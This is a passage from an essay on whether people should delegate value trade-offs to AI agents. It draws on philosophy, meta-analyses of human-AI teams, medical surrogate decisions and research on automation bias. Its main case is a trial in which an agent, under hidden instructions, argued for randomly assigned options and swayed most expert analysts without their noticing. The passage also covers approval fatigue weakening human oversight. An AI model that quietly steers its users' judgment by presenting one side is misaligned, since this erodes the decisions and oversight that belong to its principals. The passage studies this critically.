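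### Authorising public trade-offs

People may give up their own decisions if they like, but a council that lets an agent choose between a bridge and a bus depot is giving up a decision that belongs to its residents. The argument from legitimacy says that:

1. A trade-off that binds people who disagree about it needs their authorisation, either directly or through an institution that answers to them.
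2. The people affected have not authorised the weights in an AI agent's defaults.
3. So public bodies should not leave such trade-offs to an agent's defaults.

Tasioulas argues that we rightly care about the procedure behind a decision as well as its outcome, though more in some cases than in others. In a cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and few patients would mind whether it came from a doctor or a machine. In criminal sentencing, the procedure matters too, even if a robot judge would be less biased than a human one, because the defendant should get reasons they can understand from someone who shares their standing as a citizen and can be held accountable.

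Tasioulas also warns that automating a public decision can hide part of it. In bail decisions, judges consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused person's dependants, as well as whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Some proposals treat bail only as a prediction of absconding or reoffending, but a forecast can't determine how much the other factors should count. Some differences between judges may therefore be reasonable differences in how they weigh these factors. But there is also a strong case for treating like cases alike, and Tasioulas accepts that neither consistency nor room for such differences always takes priority.

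The argument from legitimacy does not rule out AI decisions that people have authorised. Tasioulas mentions a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI, and takes it as a sign of disillusionment with democracy. A poll does not authorise that change, but a referendum might. If it did, someone who cared only about authorisation would have no objection. Tasioulas would still object, because taking part in government affirms people's status as free and equal members of a community, and they would lose some of that affirmation if they voted to give up their part to AI.

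### One default in many places

A default that nobody authorised matters more when many people rely on it, as when a hundred cities use the same agent and all build depots. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno connect this uniformity to "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision makers use the same algorithm. The finding is that everyone can be worse off as a result, even if the algorithm makes each decision maker more accurate.

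Suppose five banks each refuse 30% of loan applicants, using unrelated standards. The chance that all five refuse a given applicant is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about one in 400. If the banks all use the same agent with the same default settings, all five refuse the same 30%. Each bank is within its rights and may be making better loans than before, but nobody decided that 30% of applicants should have nowhere to borrow.

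Uniformity also makes mistakes harder to notice. If half the cities built bridges, the others could see how well the bridges worked. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which generative AI improved individual people's writing or ideas but made them more alike across the group. They also worry about a feedback loop in which developers train new models on the choices of people who followed older ones. Keeping machine-written text out of the training data would not solve this, because the older models would already have influenced people's choices.

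How much AI advice makes people's judgments more uniform depends on conditions that researchers can measure. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list how few developers dominate the market, how similar their models are, how much the models adapt to each user, and how often people act on the advice. Models from different developers often favour different values when two values conflict. This limits uniformity across the market, but not among one developer's customers. AI advice might also increase diversity by reaching people who could not afford an expert.

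Uniform values are sometimes acceptable. A national speed limit imposes one trade-off between safety and time on every driver, and people can accept it because a legislature set it in public and can change it. A developer's default for an AI agent can have a similar reach without being set in public or being open to change by a legislature. Users may also take the agent's answers for neutral information and never realise that they contain a trade-off.

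### Trade-offs under a mandate

The best reply to the argument from legitimacy is that unelected people already routinely make public trade-offs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service in England should fund. For many years it generally recommended drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Patients never voted on that trade-off between money and health. But Parliament gave NICE its task, NICE published the range, companies and patient groups can appeal against its recommendations, and ministers can change what it does.

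If this is enough to make NICE's trade-offs legitimate, an agent that applied the same published range under the same arrangements would be hard to fault. An agent that used an undisclosed range would be no better than an official who did the same. The argument from legitimacy supports requiring a mandate for the weights, but leaves open whether a person or a machine should apply them.

Mateescu proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation to an agent. The principal must have authorised it, and using a product or accepting its general terms doesn't count as authorisation. The agent's authority must have clear limits, such as a spending cap or a list of decisions that need fresh approval. The principal must be able to work out what the agent did and on what authority. The principal must also be able to interrupt the agent, correct it or refuse what it proposes. Finally, delegation must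 not weaken the skills people need to supervise the agent.

These conditions concern the relationship between an agent and its user, so they are not enough for public decisions. A city could meet all five and still leave its residents with no say. It might privately choose a weight of 0.6 for safety, supervise its agent closely and overrule it whenever it liked. Residents would also need to know the weight, have a way to challenge it and be able to vote out the councillors who chose it. NICE's arrangements give patients rough equivalents of these.

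Officials' decisions also apply more narrowly than a shared default. NICE's range applies to one health service, and a new government can replace the people who set it. A council can get the same kind of control over an agent by replacing the developer's default weights with its own, which it has the authority to choose. But it can do this only for trade-offs it knows about, and an agent that works for weeks on a city's budget will make many that nobody on the council has noticed.

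Criminal sentencing is the hardest case for the reply, because an authorised rule would not give the defendant a human judge. Legislatures already limit judges' discretion with sentencing guidelines, so the public can set many of the weights in advance. But Tasioulas objects to having a machine pass the sentence, and that objection would still apply if every citizen had voted for the weights.

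## The argument that delegation is the point

Many people turn to an AI agent because making trade-offs is tiring, even though responsibility, authorship and legitimacy all give them reasons to make trade-offs themselves. Someone who asks an agent to plan a family holiday could probably find the flights and hotels alone. They want to avoid an evening of deciding whether a pool is worth being 20 minutes further from the beach. An agent that hands back that question, along with thirty others like it, leaves them with the hardest part of the job.

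The case for delegating priorities and trade-offs to AI agents rests on four claims. People have too little attention to settle every trade-off their agents run into. They also weigh objectives inconsistently, and software can apply their own weights more steadily than they do. Putting a person in charge of an AI system's decisions can make the results worse. Choosing to delegate is itself an exercise of judgment, so people can hand over a decision without abdicating. If these claims are right, people who insist on settling trade-offs themselves often spend a lot of time and decide less well.

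### Attention

Wilmers and colleagues studied work at Anthropic in 2026 and found that human attention had become the bottleneck. The company's agents began working more hours than its employees in March, and five months later they were working six times as many. The study estimated that a non-technical employee reading 250 words a minute would need about half the working week to read a week's output from their agents. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the weekly reading time by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

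Claude agents also spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Without any waiting, a ten-hour session would take about two hours. Asking fewer questions would save at most that much time, since some of the waiting was presumably for a new task rather than an answer.

Employees responded by managing their agents more actively. The share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with the same urgency whether the problem is like an unopened juice box or a bleeding finger. Some employees built an agent to triage the requests of other agents. This saves attention, but the triage agent now sets the priority of every other agent's requests by deciding which questions a person sees first.

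Anthropic is unusual because it makes the agents, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to use them for everything. Other firms are also rearranging work around AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. But interviews don't reliably show how long agents at other companies wait for answers.

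Hochstein points out that the workforce study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, unlike an idle employee, who still draws a salary. Waiting does harm when it makes a result late, but an agent that waits overnight for an answer about next month's project usually delays nothing important.

Reading everything an agent writes also takes much longer than settling its trade-offs. An engineer who spent five minutes on each of ten trade-offs a day would lose 50 minutes, which is significant but far less than 424 hours a week. One rule can also cover many cases, as the bank's fraud threshold did. The shortage of attention is therefore a good argument against having people approve each step, but a much weaker one against having them set the priorities that govern those steps. Anthropic's hiring suggests the same, since its managers now put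 more emphasis on candidates' judgment and autonomy and less on technical expertise.

### Inconsistent weights

People often give different answers to the same question on different days. Psychologists found they could reduce the resulting errors by recording many of a judge's decisions, fitting a weighted sum that reproduces them as closely as possible, and using the sum in place of the judge. The method is called bootstrapping because it seems to let judges improve on themselves.

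Lewis Goldberg tested it in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). In his data, 29 clinicians had judged from personality-test results whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. A model of the typical clinician matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinician did. Robyn Dawes listed this result with several others in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The numbers below are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

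| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students (Oregon) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The models predict better than the judges because they leave out the judges' random errors. Suppose a judge's ratings correlate at 0.8 with the model, which is the weighted sum that best fits them, and the rest of the variation in the ratings is random. The judge's accuracy is then 0.8 times the model's, so if the model's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the outcome, the judge's ratings correlate at 0.4. The judge does better than this if some of the variation the model leaves out reflects real insight.

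An agent could treat a councillor's votes in the same way. Suppose her votes on 200 past projects fit a weight of about 0.6 on safety. After an angry phone call about late buses, she votes for a bus depot instead of a bridge, as though the weight were 0.5. An agent that applied her usual weight would have picked the bridge. If she can give no reason for treating this case differently, she would probably call her vote a slip herself, and that judgment doesn't depend on how the bridge would have turned out.

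But the councillor might have a reason. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgment with statistical formulas in the 1950s, imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. In forecasting, researchers can count how often such exceptions turn out to be right, and Dawes's figures suggest that people make far too many. But no later event shows whether 0.5 or 0.6 was the right weight for a particular project. The phone call may have distracted the councillor, or she may have learned something from it about night-shift workers that she had been ignoring for 200 votes.

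Dawes's table raises a second problem for extending bootstrapping to trade-offs. Random weights with the right signs did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights did better still. Consistency helped, but the judges' particular weights contributed little. This can happen because useful predictors tend to rise and fall together, so most sensible weightings produce similar rankings. If two scores have equal variance and correlate at 0.5, a total that weights them equally correlates at 0.97 with one that weights them 70 to 30. In a trade-off, one score tends to fall as the other rises. If safety and service correlate at −0.8, the same two totals correlate at only 0.64. The weights then matter a great deal, so experiments in which they hardly mattered are little evidence that a model has the right ones.

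A model of a person also reproduces that person's consistent mistakes. If the councillor has always undervalued people who don't drive, the model will give them too little weight every time, without the occasional inconsistent vote that might have made her reconsider. And if she changed her mind two years ago, a model fitted to all 200 votes will combine her old and new weights.

Inconsistency is therefore a good reason to let an agent compare a person's decision with their earlier ones. The agent could tell the councillor that her vote implies a weight of 0.5 but she usually acts on 0.6, and let her say which she meant. For small, frequent decisions that resemble earlier ones, she might reasonably let the agent apply 0.6 without asking.

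### When a person makes the results worse

Many experiments support the claim that a person can make an AI system's decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. The analysis expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. A g of 0.5 means, roughly, that the average result in one group is better than 69% of the results in the other.

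Most of those systems predate today's generative AI, so the 2024 figures are mainly of historical interest. The same researchers now run a version that AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and uses an almost entirely different set of experiments.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
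| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but a person and an AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The 2026 estimate for that comparison comes from only 171 results, because most experiments don't test the AI alone. It falls to −0.20 without the outliers.

In the 2024 analysis, the loss appeared in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs seemed to gain (+0.19), though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was clear. The researchers suggest that creative work contains routine parts that people can leave to a machine, whereas in the decision tasks the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person usually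 made the final choice.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Pairs beat both members when the person was stronger (+0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. This is likely because people can tell when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

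The same thing happened in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection. Participants saw the verdicts of a system that was right 90% of the time, but their own answers were right 76% of the time. They would have scored 89% by accepting every verdict.

Some of the damage comes from how people and machines work together. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI advised and the person decided. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests another arrangement, in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and a tiebreaker settles their disagreements. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, in fields such as medical diagnosis and misinformation, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. People who had already made up their minds were too slow to accept correct advice, but the tiebreaker often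 chose the AI's answer when that answer was correct. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the parts of a task, though other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

A more basic objection is that the experimenters in these studies generally had to know what counted as a good result. The score for lie detection, for example, treats a false accusation and a missed lie as equally bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system judges 100 statements and makes 8 false accusations and misses 2 lies. A person who hates to accuse anyone reviews the verdicts and ends up with 2 false accusations and 22 missed lies, so accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. If a false accusation does c times as much harm as a missed lie, the total harm is 8c + 2 for the system and 2c + 22 for the person, so the person has improved the results if c is more than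 about 3.3. The experiments show that people often predict worse than machines, but an accuracy score can't show that people weigh mistakes badly, because it assumes that all mistakes are equally bad.

It is also uncertain how far machines' lead extends to open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on tasks without them. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics or code because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a research question was worth asking or a budget struck the right balance.

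Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found weaknesses in models' judgment, but showed that these can shrink quickly. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet on designing evaluations, some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. The argument for people keeping decisions may not last long if it depends on models being bad at them, but it doesn't weaken as models improve if it depends on whose priorities should count.

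### Choosing to delegate

The last claim is that people who delegate have already used their judgment. The best-known treatment of this idea is Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Second-Order Decisions* (1999). A second-order decision is a decision about how to avoid or simplify other decisions. Someone might adopt a firm rule, such as never lending money to friends, or a presumption they will override for good reason. They might also take small, reversible steps, pick at random, or delegate the choice to someone else.

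Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit compare these strategies by how many mistakes they cause and when they require effort. A rule takes thought in advance and very little afterwards. Delegation can save the person effort at both stages by shifting it to the delegate, although choosing a trustworthy delegate may take work. It makes sense when the delegate knows more, is less biased or minds the burden less. A manager might hand an agent the weekly staff rota because she has decided that her time is better spent on training. That is a decision about her own priorities, so it would be odd to say that she has given up her judgment.

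In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz explains when such deference is justified. He argues that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second person will better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directions than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Raz sees authority as a service, so a directive should rest on the reasons of the person who receives it, and it should replace that person's own weighing of those reasons, not merely add to it.

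A simple case supports the last part, extreme as it sounds. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time and you are right 60% of the time. If you follow the adviser only when you agree, you are following your own judgment and will be right 60% of the time. The people who overruled the lie detector lost part of its advantage in much this way. Raz leaves room for rejecting clear mistakes, which need not be large. If a column of whole numbers adds up to a fraction, the total is clearly wrong, but an error of several thousand might be impossible to spot without checking every line. A principal could likewise reject an itinerary that lands in the wrong city and still leave the agent to balance price against comfort.

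Raz also limits when deferring is justified, most fully in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). It is justified only when deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself. A friend with excellent judgment might choose a better spouse for you than you would, but you would still have good reason to decline the offer. Raz's theory doesn't include a list of the matters in which deferring is justified. The experiments in which people pay to keep a decision show that people care about deciding for themselves, but they don't show when people are right to care.

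An AI agent passes Raz's test only if it serves the principal's own reasons better than the principal would. An agent whose decisions are excellent only by how its developer weighs trade-offs does not pass. A principal can check this for a weekly rota by looking at a few rotas, but checking it for a month of work on a city budget is much harder, particularly since models are poor at describing their own trade-offs. If Chang is right, Raz's test also gives no support for deference in a hard choice, because the reasons favour neither option and nobody can follow them better than anyone else. Delegating such a choice can still save time.

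A decision to delegate covers only so much. The manager who handed over the rota thought about fairness between shifts and the cost of overtime. If the agent later starts giving the worst shifts to staff who never complain, she has not judged that trade-off, even though she freely chose to delegate the rota. People may also delegate in order not to look, as participants did in the die-rolling experiment when they turned a dial towards profit. So the claim is true of people who knew roughly which trade-offs they were handing over and how the agent would make them. For everyone else, choosing the agent was an exercise of judgment about the agent and not about the trade-offs. (Economists have worked out more exact conditions for when delegating pays.)

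### A patient who can no longer speak

Decisions about medical treatment test all four claims at once. Suppose a woman has had a severe stroke and cannot communicate. Doctors could restart her heart if it stopped, but she might survive with serious disabilities. Her son has to say what she would have wanted. The usual advice to keep the person concerned in charge does not help here, because someone else has to decide. The question is whether an agent should take part in that decision.

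Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The surrogates correctly predicted the patients' choices in imagined situations 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand made no clear difference.

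Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. Early work suggested that even a crude rule predicted patients' choices about as well as their relatives did. The rule was to treat if the patient had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason and communicate. An obvious objection is that a patient may not want what most people her age want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a personal version, a language model trained on things the patient had written or said.

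In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built a small prototype of such an agent with GPT-4o, now an old model. Fifteen people aged 40 and over told it their preferences and then considered five situations in which they might need resuscitation, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. The participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time.

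That figure isn't directly comparable with the much lower 68%, because the participants had just told the agent what they cared about, could see its answers, and were well enough to correct it, while the relatives had to guess. A fair comparison would give both the same information and test them on questions the patient answered separately. It would also account for patients changing their minds as they become ill, which would make both a relative's memory and an agent's training data out of date.

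Suppose a better agent reached 80%, while the son remained at 68%. If he made the final decision and always trusted his own view, the agent's accuracy would be wasted. If the agent decided, his mother would be more likely to get what she wanted. They could also answer separately. If their mistakes are unrelated and the answer is simply yes or no, they will agree about 61% of the time, and when they agree they will be right about 89% of the time. In the other 39% of cases, the agent is right almost twice as often as the son, but still wrong about a third of the time. In these cases, doctors should look for more evidence, such as an old letter or a friend who remembers a conversation. Families would gain less if they had the same mistaken picture of the patient that her letters give, because the son and the agent would then tend to make the same mistakes.

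Other things matter besides prediction. If the woman never thought about living with a severe disability, she may have had no settled preference to predict, like the owner who had never considered a parent's care home. An agent that relies on her age and religion might also reach the right answer for reasons she would have found insulting, though training the agent on her own words makes this less likely.

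She might also have cared who decided. Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked two groups of seriously ill or elderly hospital patients in the United States whether they would want their own stated wishes about resuscitation to be followed or their family and physician to decide. More than 70% in each group chose their family and physician. They may have trusted their relatives to respond to unforeseen circumstances, or wanted to spare them from carrying out a decision the relatives disagreed with. An agent that predicted these patients' treatment preferences perfectly would still have gone against their wishes if it had overruled their families. On Raz's account, too, the son's authority would need a basis beyond accuracy, which might be that his mother had good reason to want him in particular to decide.

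Relatives often find these decisions very distressing, so some patients might prefer to leave them to an agent for their family's sake. Participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops imagined an agent helping them work out their wishes while they were well, defending those wishes in a family dispute, or acting as their proxy with a person signing off. A patient who chooses among these roles while she still can is making a second-order decision of the kind Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe, and doctors have the same reason to respect it as to respect her choice of a son over a daughter as her proxy.

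Six of the fifteen participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Without an agent, the decision may fall to a doctor or public guardian who has never met them and knows little about what they would want. The case for consulting an agent with a record of what they had said about their lives would be strongest here, even if a person still had to sign the form.

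## Whether people who keep the decision actually make it

People who want to keep trade-offs for themselves and people who want to hand them to an AI agent both tend to assume that whoever keeps a decision makes it. They disagree about whether making it is worth the effort. But if people who keep a decision mostly adopt their agent's view, the first group gets much less than it hoped for, and the second is offering to hand over decisions that the agent already partly makes.

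The most direct test of the assumption is a randomised trial from October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave professional analysts an agent to work with and studied who settled the questions that had more than one reasonable answer. In their own summary, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers write that the answers to such questions depend on the experience and values of whoever decides.

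### A trial with coin flips

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of an action or event. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, on a problem from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members have signed up for its advisory service. The board wants to know whether to extend the service or drop it, based on whether it raises productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board has not defined productivity.

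An analyst has to settle four questions before having an estimate to compare with that threshold. A Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), lists the options for each question and the share of analysts who followed the agent.

| Question | One option | The other option | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
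| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | Larger producers count for more | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrolment | Direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only | The whole membership | 81% |

Each choice can change the estimate by several percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service raises productivity by 5% on the enrolled farms and would raise it by 1% on the others. The gain for the whole membership is then only 2.6%, so whether the service passes depends on the answer to the last question.

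A separate virtual coin flip for each analyst and question determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat this "lean" as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that question, and make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and let it change its mind if the evidence clearly favoured the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

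Across the four questions, analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would still have matched its lean about 50% of the time by chance, so the agent did not cause all of the 86%.

In 38 of the 200 decisions, the analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. The analyst then switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. Both groups were small, but the gap is wide. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan before involving the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different choice on two of the questions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

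A fifth coin flip set which final recommendation the agent would favour, and here the agent had less influence. About 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent leaned that way and 36% when it leaned against, an estimated effect of 17 percentage points. If the lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), so the result is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. The researchers think little was left to decide by then, because the estimate was either above or below the board's threshold.

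That explanation fits another of their results. The leans on the four earlier questions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or drop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and deserves less weight than the main result, but it shows how an agent could steer a recommendation without arguing for it. An analyst who guarded only the last step would have missed the influence on the earlier questions.

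### How the analysts explained themselves

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked why they had chosen one option over the other in each decision, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

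The last figure is less damning than it looks, because someone explaining why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reasons for doing so and may see no need to say who thought of them. People rarely credit the colleague or textbook behind a standard argument either. But the figure does show that a reader could not have found the agent's influence in the analysts' explanations. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) points out that an analysis can look sound while resting on judgment calls that its author barely considered.

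Analysts reported similar confidence whether or not they always followed the agent, so their confidence would not have helped the reader tell the two groups apart. Those who followed it on all four questions averaged 71 on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (staking one's professional reputation), and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

Expertise did not clearly protect people. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. But the analysts went against the lean in only about 28 decisions, too few to show who resisted better, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

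### How far the result reaches

The most serious limit on the result is that the agent in the trial was instructed to advocate, which most agents are not. An ordinary agent might have laid out both options or picked one without pressing it, but it would probably still have had a preference. According to a German report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers also ran the agent with no assigned lean, and it chose the same five options in 91% of the runs. Most analysts would therefore get the same lean in everyday use.

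Another limit is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. This hardly affects the 86%, since there are few ways to count how often people agreed with a coin flip, but it is another reason for caution about the borderline results. The study used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. An agronomist might have started with a firm view of what productivity means. No real farm was at stake, and analysts might argue harder if one were.

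Eleven more analysts did the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know who had used the agent found serious errors of method or code in 6 of these 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. 新智元 reports that the eleven had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. Eleven people are also too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

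Even so, the comparison weakens the case for working alone to protect one's judgment. An analyst might think hard about whether small farms should count as much as large ones, decide that they should, and then make a coding mistake that invalidates the estimate. The board would then receive a number that does not reflect the analyst's judgment.

### Persuaded or going along

新智元 quotes the economist Alex Imas comparing the result to subliminal manipulation. That seems to misdescribe the method, because the agent argued openly and did not deceive anyone about the data. Only the coin flip was secret. If a colleague had persuaded the analysts with the same honest arguments, most of us would say they had listened to advice and made up their own minds.

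One way to tell persuasion from deference, as with the city engineer, is to ask whether a bad argument would have worked as well. The trial included no bad arguments, but it did include good arguments for opposite conclusions, and analysts generally accepted whichever one they heard. This need not be a fault, since both options were defensible and a reasonable person could find a good case for either convincing.

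KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so analysts usually heard the case for only one. A judge who hears only the claimant's lawyer may be told nothing false and still be in no position to decide. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Some may have compared the options silently, but in many of these decisions the analyst probably didn't weigh what each option would gain and lose. People who are honestly persuaded still use their own judgment, but those who accept the first respectable argument without asking what can be said for the other side come close to giving it up.

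Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open how many analysts were persuaded and how many simply went along. For the cooperative, the difference may not matter much. Choosing a statistical comparison is largely a technical question, so it is sensible to defer to a well-informed colleague. But whether a small farm should count as much as a large one depends on what the cooperative is for. That trade-off was the board's to make, but the board had not noticed it, and a coin flip decided it in most of the analyses. The board would have been no better informed if an analyst had resisted the agent and followed a personal preference.

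### Automation bias and anchoring

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this kind of deference to decades of research on people who supervise machines. They begin with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. In a classic experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. When an imperfect automated aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid were more likely to miss it than students who had only the instruments. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

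The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Six readers are too few to show how large the effect is, but the result suggests that a tool tuned to help the average reader can hinder the best ones.

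The analysts in the coin-flip trial showed something closer to anchoring, the tendency to end up near a number or proposal seen before forming a view. This was not automation bias in the strict sense, because neither option was wrong. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 demonstration of anchoring, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65, although everyone could see the number came from a wheel.

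The agent said which option it favoured before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. As KIberblick points out, many analysts probably had no opinion yet, so the agent did not have to change their minds. It also gave reasons, which a wheel of fortune does not. The researchers randomised what the agent favoured but not when it spoke, so the trial cannot separate the effect of hearing a view first from the effect of the argument.

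The Transmitter also describes an experiment with estate agents that resembles the analysts' questionnaire. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price influenced their valuations as much as it did the students'. The students admitted this influence, while the estate agents mostly denied it and talked about the property's features and their professional judgment.

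These findings seem to contradict the experiments in which people overruled AI systems too often, such as the lie-detection study. Timing may explain part of the difference, since people judging whether a speaker is lying quickly form their own impression and may hold on to it. Yet 60% of the analysts who had already committed themselves still gave way when the agent disagreed. Perhaps the agent's arguments persuaded them, or perhaps people give up a methodological preference more readily than a hunch about someone's honesty. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, so there is no good basis yet for predicting whether a given reviewer will defer too much or too little.

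### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they edit a file, run a command or send a message. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a person who approves all of them without reading is right 98 times and may not learn about the other two mistakes until much later. People then stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, observe that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, so asking too often creates a safety problem.

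Claude Code users let the agent act without asking more often as they gain experience, according to Anthropic figures reported in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. People with fewer than 50 sessions do this in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

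Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may not be giving up control. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, reports that people with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs their attention. Supervisors who watch for trouble instead of reading every prompt may well exercise more real control than they did before.

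That reading is plausible, but the data record only how often people interrupt, so they can't establish whether people choose the right moments. Longer stretches of work also contain more to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions are enthusiasts, who may have trusted the agent more from the start.

We can't learn much about trade-offs from approvals or interruptions. A permission prompt is about whether the agent may run a script, not whether the script should weight farms equally. An analyst could read every prompt in the coin-flip trial carefully without being asked to approve the agent's lean. Interruptions are more promising because people can use them to object to anything they notice. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts that make noticing less likely, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do,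 or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests.

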